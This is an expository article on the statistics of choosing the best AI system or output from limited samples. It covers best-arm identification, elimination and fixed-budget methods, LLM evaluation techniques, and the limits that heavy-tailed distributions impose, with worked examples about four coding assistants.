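# Choosing the best of several AI outputs or systems from limited samples, with unknown quality distributions and distribution shift

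## The selection problem and the terms it needs

Choosing the best of several AI outputs or systems is a statistical decision problem. A developer doesn't know how good each candidate is and can test them only a limited number of times before committing to one. With so few samples, luck can make a mediocre candidate look best. Statisticians have long studied this problem as ranking and selection. Machine-learning researchers treat it as part of the theory of multi-armed bandits, named after the image of a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("arms") whose payouts he does not know.

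A company must adopt one of four coding assistants, A, B, C and D. On the kind of programming task the company has, A writes a working program with probability 0.80, B with 0.75, C with 0.70 and D with 0.60. The company does not know these numbers and can only set tasks and count successes. The gap between A and a rival, written Δ, is 0.05 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.20 for D. Most of the difficulty is in telling A from B, because if the company gives them twenty separate tasks each, B solves more than A over a quarter of the time.

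### Choosing a system, choosing an output, deciding when to stop

The company is choosing among four systems, A, B, C and D. A system may be a model, a prompt or a policy. In general there are K candidate systems, and system i has a quality distribution Pᵢ with mean μᵢ. The selector (whoever or whatever makes the choice) knows none of these distributions. It chooses which system to draw each sample from, and names a winner after T samples. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification* (2022) describes this set-up, which is usually called best-arm identification in work on bandits. *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard versions. With a fixed budget, the selector has a set number of samples and tries to maximise its probability of choosing correctly. With fixed confidence, the selector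 sets a tolerable probability of error and tries to reach it with few samples. The sample complexity of a guarantee is the number of samples it requires.

Samples can be expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites costs of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and roughly $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine benchmarks, with each figure covering only one run. Sometimes trusted labels are scarcer than model calls. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) studies how to choose the few queries people should annotate from a large pool to best identify the strongest model.

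Suppose the company has adopted A. It can still ask A for N programs for the same task and keep one. The most common rule for this choice of output is best-of-N, which scores all N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A perfect scorer would identify the best program, because each is a finished object that the company will use as it stands. Even with a perfect scorer, the earlier choice between systems A and B would still depend partly on chance, because each system was tried on only twenty tasks. More samples from each system would reduce the effect of chance.

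The number N need not be fixed beforehand, and then the company also has to decide when to stop. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, model each generation as a closed box that costs c to open and holds a reward v drawn from an unknown distribution. A selector who stops after T boxes keeps the best reward found and pays for every box, so the payoff is

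max(v₁, …, v_T) − cT.

A selector working at fixed confidence also stops at a time that depends on the data. It stops once it has enough evidence about the candidates, whereas the search through the boxes stops once another candidate is no longer worth its price.

### Quality, score and the source of the samples

Quality is what the selector wants to maximise, measured by a trusted standard. A program has quality 1 if a full review by an experienced engineer finds that it does what the user asked, and 0 otherwise. The success rates of the four assistants measure quality. A score is an observable stand-in for quality, such as the share of a short test suite that the program passes. The scorer produces the score and can be a test suite, a human or AI judge, or a reward model (a model trained to predict how good people would find an output). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and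 colleagues, 2025) uses r\* for the true reward and r̂ for the reward model's estimate, and measures the scorer's error by the average of (r̂ − r\*)² over the system's outputs.

Most guarantees assume that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. The company gets i.i.d. samples if it picks every test task at random from a very large pool and starts the assistant afresh each time. Real data often violate this assumption. Zierahn and colleagues give the examples of a product whose appeal declines as its novelty wears off and a website whose sales vary with the day of the week. Tolochinsky and colleagues point out that even an ordinary benchmark violates it slightly, because an evaluator who never repeats an example changes the remaining pool with each draw.

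Samples are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint probability. All i.i.d. samples are exchangeable, but exchangeable samples, such as repeated answers to the same task, need not be independent. Suppose that D always solves half of the company's tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.20, so its overall rate is 0.60. The company picks a task at random and asks D for two programs. The programs are exchangeable, since swapping them doesn't change the joint probability, but they are not independent. A first success makes it more likely that the task is one that D always solves, so both programs work with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52, compared with 0.36 if they were independent.

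Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that the selector sampled and the one that matters when the choice is in use. If 80% of the test tasks are in Python and 20% in C++, while the company's actual work is 60% Python and 40% C++, there is a shift. Total variation distance measures its size. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, or, in the notation of *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024),

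TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A in this formula ranges over events and "sup" means the largest value or its limit. If the tasks within each language stay the same, the distance between the two mixtures of tasks is 0.20. It follows from the definition that no event concerning a single task can change its probability by more than 0.20. Assistant A, with its rate of 0.80 on the test mixture, therefore succeeds on at least 60% of the actual work, so long as it handles any given task as it did in testing. It sinks to that floor if it solves every Python task and no C++ task.

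Shift also weakens the guarantees of other statistical methods by amounts measured in total variation distance. Conformal prediction, for instance, puts a range around a model's prediction so that the range contains the true value at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) considers data that are independent but drift over time. It shows that, with equal weight on all past data, the rate drops by at most twice the average total variation distance between each earlier data point's distribution and that of the new one.

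### What "best" can mean

For pass-or-fail quality, the natural measure of a system is its mean, which is its success rate, and by that measure A is the best of the four. With finer grades, the best system can depend on the measure chosen. Suppose a grader marks programs from 0 to 100. A steady assistant always scores 70, while an erratic one scores 60 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise. The steady assistant has the higher mean (70 against 64) and the higher median (70 against 60), but the erratic one has the higher 95th percentile (100 against 70).

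*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) gives reasons for ranking by a quantile, the value below which a chosen share of the distribution lies. Quantiles are less sensitive to outliers than the mean, and they make sense for grades that have an order but no meaningful distances, such as "poor", "fair" and "good". They are of little use when the only outcomes are success and failure. Each of the four coding assistants succeeds more than half the time, so the median result is a success for all of them and cannot be used to rank them.

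A company that draws many programs and keeps the best will care about the maximum instead. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, compare the largest value that a selector finds in n draws with the largest expected maximum that any single system would have given in n draws. On this standard the ranking can depend on n. Assuming the company can recognise the best program when it has it, the erratic assistant's expected best mark is 60 + 40(1 − 0.9ⁿ). This is 67.6 for two draws, 70.8 for three and about 95 for twenty, so the erratic assistant overtakes the steady one at the third draw. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) argues that the problem has no well-defined best arm. For any selection policy there are distributions on which it does worse, even in the long run, than someone who knew from the start which single system to sample. When the goal is the highest mean, many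 policies do as well as that person in the long run.

### What a guarantee can say

The simplest guarantee is that the probability of correct selection, meaning the probability that the selector picks the best candidate, is at least 1 − δ. This probability describes the procedure before any samples are drawn, not the particular winner it picks. A common relaxation accepts any candidate whose mean is within ε of the best mean. Bandit theorists call a procedure that picks such a candidate with probability at least 1 − δ an (ε, δ)-PAC procedure, for "probably approximately correct". A bound on error is of little use without a bound on the number of samples. Under the definition that Zierahn and colleagues use, a procedure that never stops meets the error requirement because it never picks a wrong winner.

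Regret is the quality lost by choosing as one did instead of choosing the best available option. For a choice of system, *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) defines the expected simple regret as the average of μ\* − μ_J, where μ\* is the highest mean and J is the system that the selector names. Regret and the probability of correct selection can rank two procedures in opposite orders. Let one procedure end on A 70% of the time, on B 25% and on C 5%, and let another end on A 90% of the time and on D 10%. The procedure that finds A more often loses more on average:

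0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0175 for the one that finds A 70% of the time;

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 for the one that finds A 90% of the time.

A company that only wants working programs should prefer the smaller loss, but one that plans to publish a ranking may not. Regret can also accumulate over repeated choices. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) adds up the difference in loss, across a stream of prompts, between the models its method selects and the single model that would have been best for the whole stream.

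A guarantee can also state that the expected quality of the choice is at least some fraction of the best achievable value. To interpret that fraction, one needs to know what fraction a choice made without testing would achieve. A company that picks one of the four assistants at random expects a success rate of 0.7125, which is already 89% of A's 0.80. Fractions are also hard to interpret for reward-model scores whose zero is arbitrary, because adding ten points to every score changes the ratios but not the regrets.

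### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Two elementary results carry most of the later arguments. Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality that bears his name in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. In words: the average of many independent, bounded observations is unlikely to lie far from its expected value, and the bound on the probability of a given error shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate. In the form that Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives, let Sₙ be the sum of independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ, with Xᵢ always between aᵢ and bᵢ. Then for any t > 0

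P(Sₙ − E(Sₙ) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²),

and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. For quality between 0 and 1, each range has length 1 and the sum in the denominator is n. Let all n observations have the same mean μ, write μ̂ for their average and set t = nε. Adding the two directions gives

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side depends on the distribution only through its range, so the inequality suits a selector who knows nothing else, but the bound is conservative. If the company tests A on 100 tasks, the bound on the probability of misjudging its success rate by 0.10 or more is 27%, while the actual probability is below 2%. With 200 tasks the bound falls to 3.7%. To bring it down to a chosen δ, the company needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) tasks. For δ = 0.05, halving ε from 0.10 to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, from 185 to 738.

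The inequality needs independence, and it needs an n that does not depend on the results. A company that watches the running average and stops when it likes what it sees cannot claim this bound. (Sampling without replacement from a fixed benchmark does no harm, as Hoeffding proved in the same paper.)

The union bound handles several estimates at once. The probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities:

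P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_K) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E_K).

The union bound does not require the events to be independent. If the company wants all K of its estimates to be accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, it can allow each one a failure probability of δ/K. The guarantee then covers whichever assistant the company picks, even though it picks using the same estimates.

With 200 tasks for each of the four assistants and ε = 0.10, the two results together bound the probability of any bad estimate by 4 × 2 exp(−4), or about 15%. So with probability at least 85%, all four observed rates are within 0.10 of the true rates. In that case A's observed rate is above 0.70 and D's is below it, so D cannot come out ahead of A, although B and C still can.

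## Finding the system with the best average quality

Two hundred tasks per assistant are too few to reliably distinguish A from B and C. The number of additional trials the company needs depends on how it divides them among the four assistants. We assume for now that it draws a fresh random task for every trial, so the results are i.i.d., and that every result lies between 0 and 1 (quality with heavier tails needs other estimators).

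### Testing every system equally

The simplest plan gives each assistant the same number of tasks, n, and picks the one with the highest observed rate. The company errs if some rival's average reaches A's. Take B, and write μ̂_A and μ̂_B for the two averages. The difference μ̂_B − μ̂_A is a sum of 2n independent terms, each with a range of 1/n, and its expected value is −Δ. The squared ranges in Hoeffding's inequality therefore add up to 2n × 1/n² = 2/n, which gives

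P(μ̂_B ≥ μ̂_A) ≤ exp(−2Δ² / (2/n)) = exp(−nΔ²).

C and D have larger gaps, so the same bound covers them too. By the union bound over three rivals, the probability of a wrong choice is at most 3 exp(−nΔ²). Setting this to 5% with Δ = 0.05 gives

n ≥ ln(3/0.05) / Δ² = ln(60) / 0.05² ≈ 1,638

trials per assistant, or 6,552 in all.

The number of trials needed for each system grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. With 100 systems instead of four, the company would need 3,037 trials for each, less than twice as many. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of trials.

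The bound is also very loose. The actual probability of error after 1,638 trials each is about 0.03% by a normal approximation, and about 380 trials each would have kept it to 5%. But calculating these figures requires already knowing the success rates. If the company gives all four assistants the same tasks, their results on each task are no longer independent, and the number of trials needed for the guarantee doubles to 3,276 each. In practice, sharing tasks usually makes the comparison more accurate, because assistants tend to fail on the same hard tasks and much of the random variation in task difficulty cancels out.

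### Dropping weak systems early

Equal testing uses 1,638 trials on D, though far fewer are enough to tell that D is worse than A. Successive elimination stops testing such candidates early. The company tests all the remaining assistants equally, periodically checks the results, and drops any assistant that trails the leader by more than chance could plausibly explain.

Suppose it checks after 400 and 1,200 tasks each and picks a winner after 1,727. Every check is another chance to drop A by mistake, so the company has to divide its 5% error allowance. It allows 0.5% for each of the two checks and 4% for the final choice. By the calculation above, the probability that a given rival leads A by w or more after n tasks is at most exp(−nw²). For three rivals and an allowance of 0.5%, this gives a threshold of

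w = √(ln(3/0.005) / n),

which is 0.126 after 400 tasks and 0.073 after 1,200. The company drops any assistant that is further behind the leader than that.

D's average quality is 0.20 below A's, so D has about a 99% chance of being eliminated at the first check. C's is 0.10 below A's, and C has about a 94% chance of being eliminated by the second check. A and B are usually tested to the end. The total is then 400 + 1,200 + 2 × 1,727 = 5,054 trials, 23% fewer than under equal testing. A and B each get 89 more tasks than under equal testing because of the two extra checks.

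This schedule still relies on the company knowing that the smallest gap is at least 0.05. The general version of successive elimination doesn't need to know any gap. It checks after every round, widens the thresholds to allow for an unlimited number of checks, and stops when one candidate is left. A rival with gap Δ then drops out after a number of trials proportional to 1/Δ², times a logarithmic factor. Adding up over the rivals gives the hardness sum

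H = Σ 1/Δᵢ² = 1/0.05² + 1/0.10² + 1/0.20² = 400 + 100 + 25 = 525.

B alone accounts for 76% of the total of 525. A needs as much testing as B, its closest competitor, which adds another 400 and brings the total to 925. Testing all four systems equally corresponds to 4 × 400 = 1,600. The saving is much larger when there are many weak candidates. With 100 systems, of which one trails the best by 0.05 and the other 98 trail it by 0.20, the total is 3,250, compared with 40,000 for equal testing.

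### How few trials could be enough

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a lower bound showing that no procedure for the fixed-confidence problem can improve on the 1/Δ² scaling. The argument is known as a change of measure. As *Optimal Best Markovian Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2019) explains, a procedure that can find the best arm must at least be able to distinguish two statistically similar situations with different best arms.

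Imagine a second world in which B's success rate is a hair above 0.80 and everything else is the same. In this world the right choice is B. A procedure that errs at most 5% of the time in either world must pick A with probability at least 95% in the real world and at most 5% in the imagined one. Its behaviour has to differ sharply between the two, and only the trials on B can make it differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, Q), measures how much evidence one observation from P gives on average against Q. If Nᵢ is the number of trials on assistant i, with distribution Pᵢ in the real world and Qᵢ in the imagined one, then

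Σ E[Nᵢ] · KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) ≥ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ).

The right-hand side is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. On the left, only B's term is non-zero, and each trial on B contributes about 0.0074. So any procedure with this guarantee must test B at least 359 times on average. The same argument gives minimums of 94 trials for C and 25 for D. For small gaps, the divergence is roughly proportional to Δ², so any such procedure needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² trials.

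In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016), Garivier and Kaufmann sharpened the bound by considering all such imagined worlds, including those where A is slightly worse than it really is and B slightly better. For any division of the trials among the assistants, one of these worlds is the hardest to rule out. The best division makes that world as easy to rule out as possible. For the four assistants, it puts about 47% of the trials on A, 45% on B, 7% on C and under 2% on D, and the lower bound comes to about 1,610 trials in total. The plan with 380 trials for each assistant can use fewer, 1,520, because the bound applies only to procedures that keep to a 5% error whatever the true rates are, and this plan does not. If B's rate were 0.79, the plan would pick B over A more than a third of the time.

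The company can't compute the best division in advance, since it depends on the unknown rates. Track-and-Stop, the procedure that Garivier and Kaufmann propose, estimates it along the way:

1. Test every system once.
2. Compute the division of trials that would be best if the current estimates were correct.
3. Test the system that is furthest below its share, but from time to time test any system that has had very few trials, in case its early results were unlucky.
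4. Stop when the evidence against every world with a different winner, measured by a likelihood ratio, passes a threshold set by δ.

*A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021) distinguishes two ways to do the third step, following either the latest computed shares or the sum of all shares computed so far.

As δ goes to zero, the expected number of trials under Track-and-Stop matches the lower bound. The proof covers only this limit, so it doesn't guarantee an average of 1,610 trials at δ = 0.05. According to *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022), the compulsory tests of neglected systems are one of the main reasons Track-and-Stop performs poorly in practice. The paper describes a variant that replaces these tests with optimistic confidence intervals, and combines it with elimination. The proof also assumes that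 success rates stay constant during testing, and Track-and-Stop can fail when they change.

### Working to a fixed budget

Successive halving divides a fixed budget into equal rounds, tests all the remaining systems equally in each round and then drops the worse half. It can be used without knowing the gaps in average quality between the systems. With four assistants and 1,600 trials, there are two rounds. Each assistant gets 200 tasks in the first, and the top two get 400 more each in the second, for a total of 600. If the company instead split the trials equally, each assistant would get 400 tasks and the company would pick the wrong one about 4.5% of the time. Successive halving reduces this to about 2%.

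Kaufmann and colleagues showed that when a selector compares two systems without knowing their quality distributions, the problem may have lower complexity with a fixed budget than when the selector can choose when to stop. This is surprising because a selector with a fixed budget can't keep sampling when the results are unclear. By contrast, the freedom to stop early does save samples when statisticians test one fully specified hypothesis against another.

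*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi et al., 2024) applies UCB-E, a fixed-budget method, to choosing models and prompts. Each system gets an upper confidence bound, which is its average score so far plus √(a/n), where n is the number of examples it has been run on and a controls how much the method explores. UCB-E picks the system with the highest bound, runs it on a random example it has not seen, and repeats until the budget runs out. After a few trials, a weak system's bound stays below those of the leaders, so UCB-E stops running it.

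The guarantee for UCB-E, which Zhou and colleagues take over from earlier bandit theory, is that with K systems and a budget of T trials the probability of finding the best one is at least

1 − 2TK exp(−(T − K) / (18H)).

The hardness sum H controls how fast the error shrinks, but the bound's constants are very loose. For the four coding assistants, H = 525, and the lower bound on the chance of choosing the best one stays below zero until the budget reaches about 131,000 trials. Guaranteeing a 95% chance takes about 161,000 trials, while equal testing gives the same guarantee with 6,552. The bound also requires the developer to set the parameter *a* using H, which depends on the unknown gaps.

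So the practical case for UCB-E rests on experiments. Running all 153 models of the AlpacaEval benchmark on its 805 instructions costs almost $800, and running 205 prompts on 784 school mathematics problems takes 78 GPU hours. Zhou and colleagues report that their methods, tested on six datasets with 50 repetitions each, found the top system with 5–15% of the usual evaluations, while equal testing needed at least 90% on some datasets. Savings of this size are plausible when most candidates are clearly worse than the best, as in the example with 100 systems above.

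The other method, UCB-E-LRF, adds predictions of scores it has not observed. It arranges the scores in a table with one row per system and one column per example. Examples that are hard for one system tend to be hard for others, so a few hidden factors may describe most of the table. If there were exactly one such factor, K + m − 1 suitably placed scores would determine all K × m entries. The method fits such a model several times, leaving out some of the known scores at random each time, and uses the disagreement between the fits to measure uncertainty. It then runs the most promising system on the example whose score is most uncertain. In the experiments, it did best when the top systems were close in quality, while plain UCB-E did best when the gaps were large. The guarantee covers only plain UCB-E.

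### Using predicted scores without bias

Predicted scores can be systematically wrong. Suppose the fitted model predicts that a system will solve 70% of a benchmark, but the system solves only 60%. If the evaluator treats the predictions as real scores, the system will look too good until it has tried most of the benchmark, and the evaluator may choose it over a better one. PULSE, a method proposed by Tolochinsky and colleagues, corrects for this. At each step it takes the system's known scores and fills in the rest with predictions. Then it runs the system on one unseen example drawn at random, measures how far off the prediction was, and corrects the total by that error times the number of unseen examples. Averaged over the random draw, this correction equals the total error of the predictions, so the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are. A single correction is very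 noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from all its steps.

Good predictions leave only small errors to correct, which makes the estimates less noisy. PULSE gives the predictions a weight between 0 and 1. With the ideal weight, the variance of each single-step estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true scores on the unseen examples. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the variance by a quarter. If the predictions are useless, the ideal weight is zero and PULSE uses only the observed scores. In practice, PULSE has to estimate the ideal weight from past data.

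Tolochinsky and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and derive a lower bound on the probability of finding the best model. The bound accounts for drawing examples without replacement and repeatedly refitting the predictions. As with UCB-E, it is too loose to explain the results, since it is negative at a = 1, the setting in their experiments. The experiments used real results for 4,400 models on 21,500 questions. They used the older half of the models to learn which questions resemble each other and the newer half as candidates. Over 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. The version that treated predictions as real scores did worse than both at every budget, so an evaluator who cannot correct the predictions is better off not using them.

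### Choosing which answers to annotate

When trusted labels are scarcer than model calls, a developer can run every model on every query but have only some of the queries judged. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic et al., 2025) presents a method for choosing those queries, called LLM Selector. It tracks the probability that each model is the best, and picks the query whose annotation it estimates would most reduce the uncertainty. Because the answers have not yet been judged, it bases this estimate on ten crude "weak judges", which favour answers worded like those of the other models. The real judge then compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, and LLM Selector updates the probabilities.

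The evidence for LLM Selector comes from experiments by Durmazkeser and colleagues on 151 models and six benchmarks. To identify the best model in every repetition, LLM Selector needed 58% fewer annotated queries than the best competing method on Arena-Hard, 50% fewer on MediQA and 40% fewer on MT-Bench. On the other three benchmarks it needed about as many. The judges were AI models, so "best" means best according to their judgments.

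A later method from largely the same group, SELECT-LLM, replaces the weak judges with a direct comparison of the models' answers. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* also derives its rule from information gain, through a series of approximations. The rule picks the query on which the models most likely to be the best give the most dissimilar answers, since an annotation can't separate models that all give the same answer. After a person supplies the reference answer, the method raises the probability that models with similar answers are the best. In experiments with 156 models and 23 datasets, SELECT-LLM needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest competitor to find the best model in all repetitions.

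SELECT-LLM has no proof of correctness either, and leaves theoretical guarantees to future work. The Hoeffding argument doesn't apply because queries chosen for disagreement are not a random sample. The experiments also show a risk in stopping early. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, at the budget where SELECT-LLM found the best model 70% of the time, its 95th-percentile loss was 14.4%, compared with 2.4% for randomly chosen queries. SELECT-LLM's loss had fallen to 2.2% by the point where it found the best model 80% of the time. A developer who can collect only a few annotations and wants to avoid a bad model might reasonably prefer random queries.

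### Comparing two robot policies

Trials are especially scarce in robotics, where someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting. An ordinary significance test, like Hoeffding's bound, requires that the number of trials not depend on the results. Their method, STEP, lets researchers check the results after every pair of trials, up to a maximum they set in advance.

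STEP computes its stopping rule before the first trial. After n trials of each policy, the decision to stop depends only on how many times each has succeeded. For every n, STEP finds the largest set of outcomes at which the researcher may stop and declare a winner while keeping the total probability of a false alarm within a limit that grows linearly with n. The limit must hold in the worst case, when the two policies are equally good, across a fine grid of possible success rates. This controls the error by construction, but the evidence that STEP also stops almost as early as possible is numerical. Snyder and colleagues simulated 45 pairs of success rates, 5,000 times each, and compared STEP with an ideal test that knows the true rates.

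On real robots, the number of trials needed depended strongly on the gap between success rates. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have settled the comparison after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the chosen maximum. In a task where the robot puts a carrot on a plate, the success rates were 59% and 68% in one comparison and 68% and 76% in another. Neither STEP nor the two older sequential methods could settle either comparison after 100 trials per policy. If the observed rates were the true ones, the researchers would have to allow for about 500 trials. This is roughly consistent with the 1/Δ² law, by which a gap of 9 points should take about 16 times as many trials as a gap of 36. In a simulated comparison over three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while the older methods needed 554 and 578.

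### Near-ties and the ε-optimal target

Comparing two assistants takes more trials when their success rates are closer, even though a wrong choice then does less harm. If B's success rate were 0.795 instead of 0.75, the number of trials required for the guarantee under equal testing would rise from 1,638 to about 164,000 per assistant. A company that chose B by mistake would lose only one working program in every 200 tasks. For a gap of Δ between the success rates, the required number of trials scales with 1/Δ² and the loss from a wrong choice scales with Δ.

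For two systems with n trials each and a gap of Δ between their true success rates, the expected loss is at most Δ exp(−nΔ²). This bound is largest when Δ = 1/√(2n), because a smaller gap makes a mistake less harmful and a larger one makes it less likely. With 400 trials each, that gap is about 0.035, and the company expects to lose at most about 0.021 in success rate.

With an ε-optimal target, the kind that an (ε, δ)-PAC procedure meets, the procedure only has to rule out assistants that are more than ε worse than the best. In the hardness sum, every gap smaller than ε counts as ε, so no rival can contribute more than 1/ε². Equal testing then needs ln(60)/ε² trials for each of the four assistants, whatever the true gaps are. For ε = 0.05 this is the same 1,638 as before, but the company no longer has to assume anything about the smallest gap. If B's true rate is 0.795, the company may well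 choose B, and the guarantee still holds. A stricter target of ε = 0.02 would take 10,236 trials each.

The ε-optimal target also handles exact ties, which cause trouble for procedures that must identify a single winner. If two systems are equally good, successive elimination without a tolerance will usually keep testing them forever. The guarantees for UCB-E and PULSE also assume a unique best system. According to *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025), there was no complete proof that Track-and-Stop is optimal when several systems tie for best. Degenne and Koolen had found a modified version that works when the number of tied systems is unknown, and the 2025 paper adds one for when it is known. A company choosing a coding assistant seldom needs either version, since it can take any of the tied systems.

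## How far selection works without knowing the distributions

The guarantees for comparing average quality assumed nothing about the distributions except that every result lies between 0 and 1. Without this assumption or another in its place, no fixed number of tests can guarantee a better choice between two systems than a coin toss.

### Bounded quality and a rare disaster

A company that counts working programs doesn't need to assume anything about the shape of the distribution. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) describes a confidence interval (a range computed from the data that contains the true mean at a stated rate). The interval is valid for any number of independent results between 0 and 1, even if their distributions differ, as long as they have the same mean.

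Now suppose that some outputs can do serious damage. System E has a mean quality of 0.80. System F solves 82% of its tasks, except that one output in 10,000 deletes a customer's data, which the company scores as −1,000. F's true mean is

0.9999 × 0.82 + 0.0001 × (−1,000) ≈ 0.72,

so E is better. But 1,000 trials of F contain no disaster with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The company then sees an average of about 0.82, and the usual 95% confidence interval, based on a normal approximation, runs from about 0.80 to 0.84. If one disaster does occur, the observed average drops to about −0.18. Almost no sample of 1,000 trials has an average near the true mean.

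Discarding the −1,000 as an outlier would be a mistake. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) point out in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* that such rare values belong to the distribution, and that removing them changes the quantity being estimated. Without the disasters, the company would be estimating F's quality only when no disaster occurs.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies if the company knows that no output can score below −1,000. The range of possible scores is then 1,001 instead of 1, and the required number of trials grows with the square of the range. Estimating F's mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 740 million trials instead of 738.

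### Why some limit on the tails is necessary

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no test of a mean is effective when we know only that the distribution has a mean. The proof works by moving a tiny probability to an extreme value.

Suppose F never causes disasters, so its mean is 0.82 and F is the right choice over E. Take any procedure that tests F n times, and let q be the probability that it picks F. Now change F so that each output has probability γ of scoring −h. With probability (1 − γ)ⁿ, none of the n trials produces such an output, and the data look exactly as before. The procedure therefore still picks F with probability at least q(1 − γ)ⁿ. If γ = 0.01/n, this is at least 0.99q. A disaster score of −2n is then enough to bring F's mean below 0.80 and make F the wrong choice. Even after a million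 trials, the company could have missed a disaster that has a probability of one in 100 million and scores −2 million.

The procedure errs with probability 1 − q in the first case and at least 0.99q in the second. For any q, at least one of these probabilities is 49.7% or more, and a smaller γ brings this bound arbitrarily close to 50%.

Confidence intervals for the mean have the same problem. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a method that is valid for every distribution on the real line with a finite mean cannot return intervals of finite length. Knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help if its size is unknown. Hammouda and colleagues note that every method that always returns a finite interval will almost always miss the mean for some distributions with finite variance.

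A selector who can keep sampling when in doubt does no better. *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions* (Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn, 2019) shows this with the change-of-measure bound used earlier for the coding assistants. For a 5% chance of error, that bound requires an average of at least 2.65 trials divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a system's real and imagined distributions. Between a harmless F and an F with one disaster in 10,000 outputs, the divergence is −ln(0.9999), or about 0.0001. A procedure that is reliable in both cases must therefore test a harmless F about 26,500 times on average. If the probability of disaster is one in a million, it must test F about 2.65 million times. If there is no limit on how rare and how harmful a disaster can be, the expected number of trials is infinite.

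Agrawal and colleagues prove the result for the opposite tail, where a system that looks weak might occasionally produce very high values. They take the system's distribution, choose a high value y, multiply all the probabilities below y by e⁻ᵃ and move the freed probability beyond y. The divergence from the original is at most a, which can be arbitrarily small, but the mean grows without limit as y increases. A procedure that must work for every such distribution needs infinitely many samples on average from every system except the best, even if the actual systems are well behaved. Knowing that all the distributions have light tails does not change this unless the selector also has a numerical bound on those tails.

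If the company knows only that no output can score above 1, enough trials can show that F is worse than E, but never that it is better. This is because counting each disaster as 0 gives an average that can only overstate F's quality. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which values are known only to be non-negative.

### What has to be known about the tails

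A distribution is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent results then satisfies

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε² / (2σ²)).

Results between 0 and 1 are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, which gives Hoeffding's bound again. Unbounded scores can be sub-Gaussian too, but the developer has to know an upper bound on σ.

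For heavier tails, a known limit on the variance σ² is enough to bound the error. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n trials is off by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(nε²). F's variance is about 100, almost all of it due to the disasters, so estimating its mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 800,000 trials. This is far fewer than 740 million, but the number now grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Splitting the results into groups and taking the median of the group averages restores the logarithm. The error of this estimate is at most a constant times σ√(ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

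Computing the median of the group averages doesn't require knowing σ, but judging its accuracy does. For F after 1,000 trials, σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) is about 0.55 at δ = 0.05, so the guarantee easily allows an estimate of 0.82 when the true mean is 0.72. A company that saw no disaster in 1,000 trials would estimate σ as 0.38 instead of 10, and would think its estimate of the mean was 26 times more accurate than the guarantee supports.

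Hammouda and colleagues measure this loss of information with an effective sample size nα. Let ξ = (X − μ)/σ be the standardised result. Then α is the largest γ for which

E[ξ² · 1(ξ² ≤ nγ / ln(1/δ))] ≥ γ,

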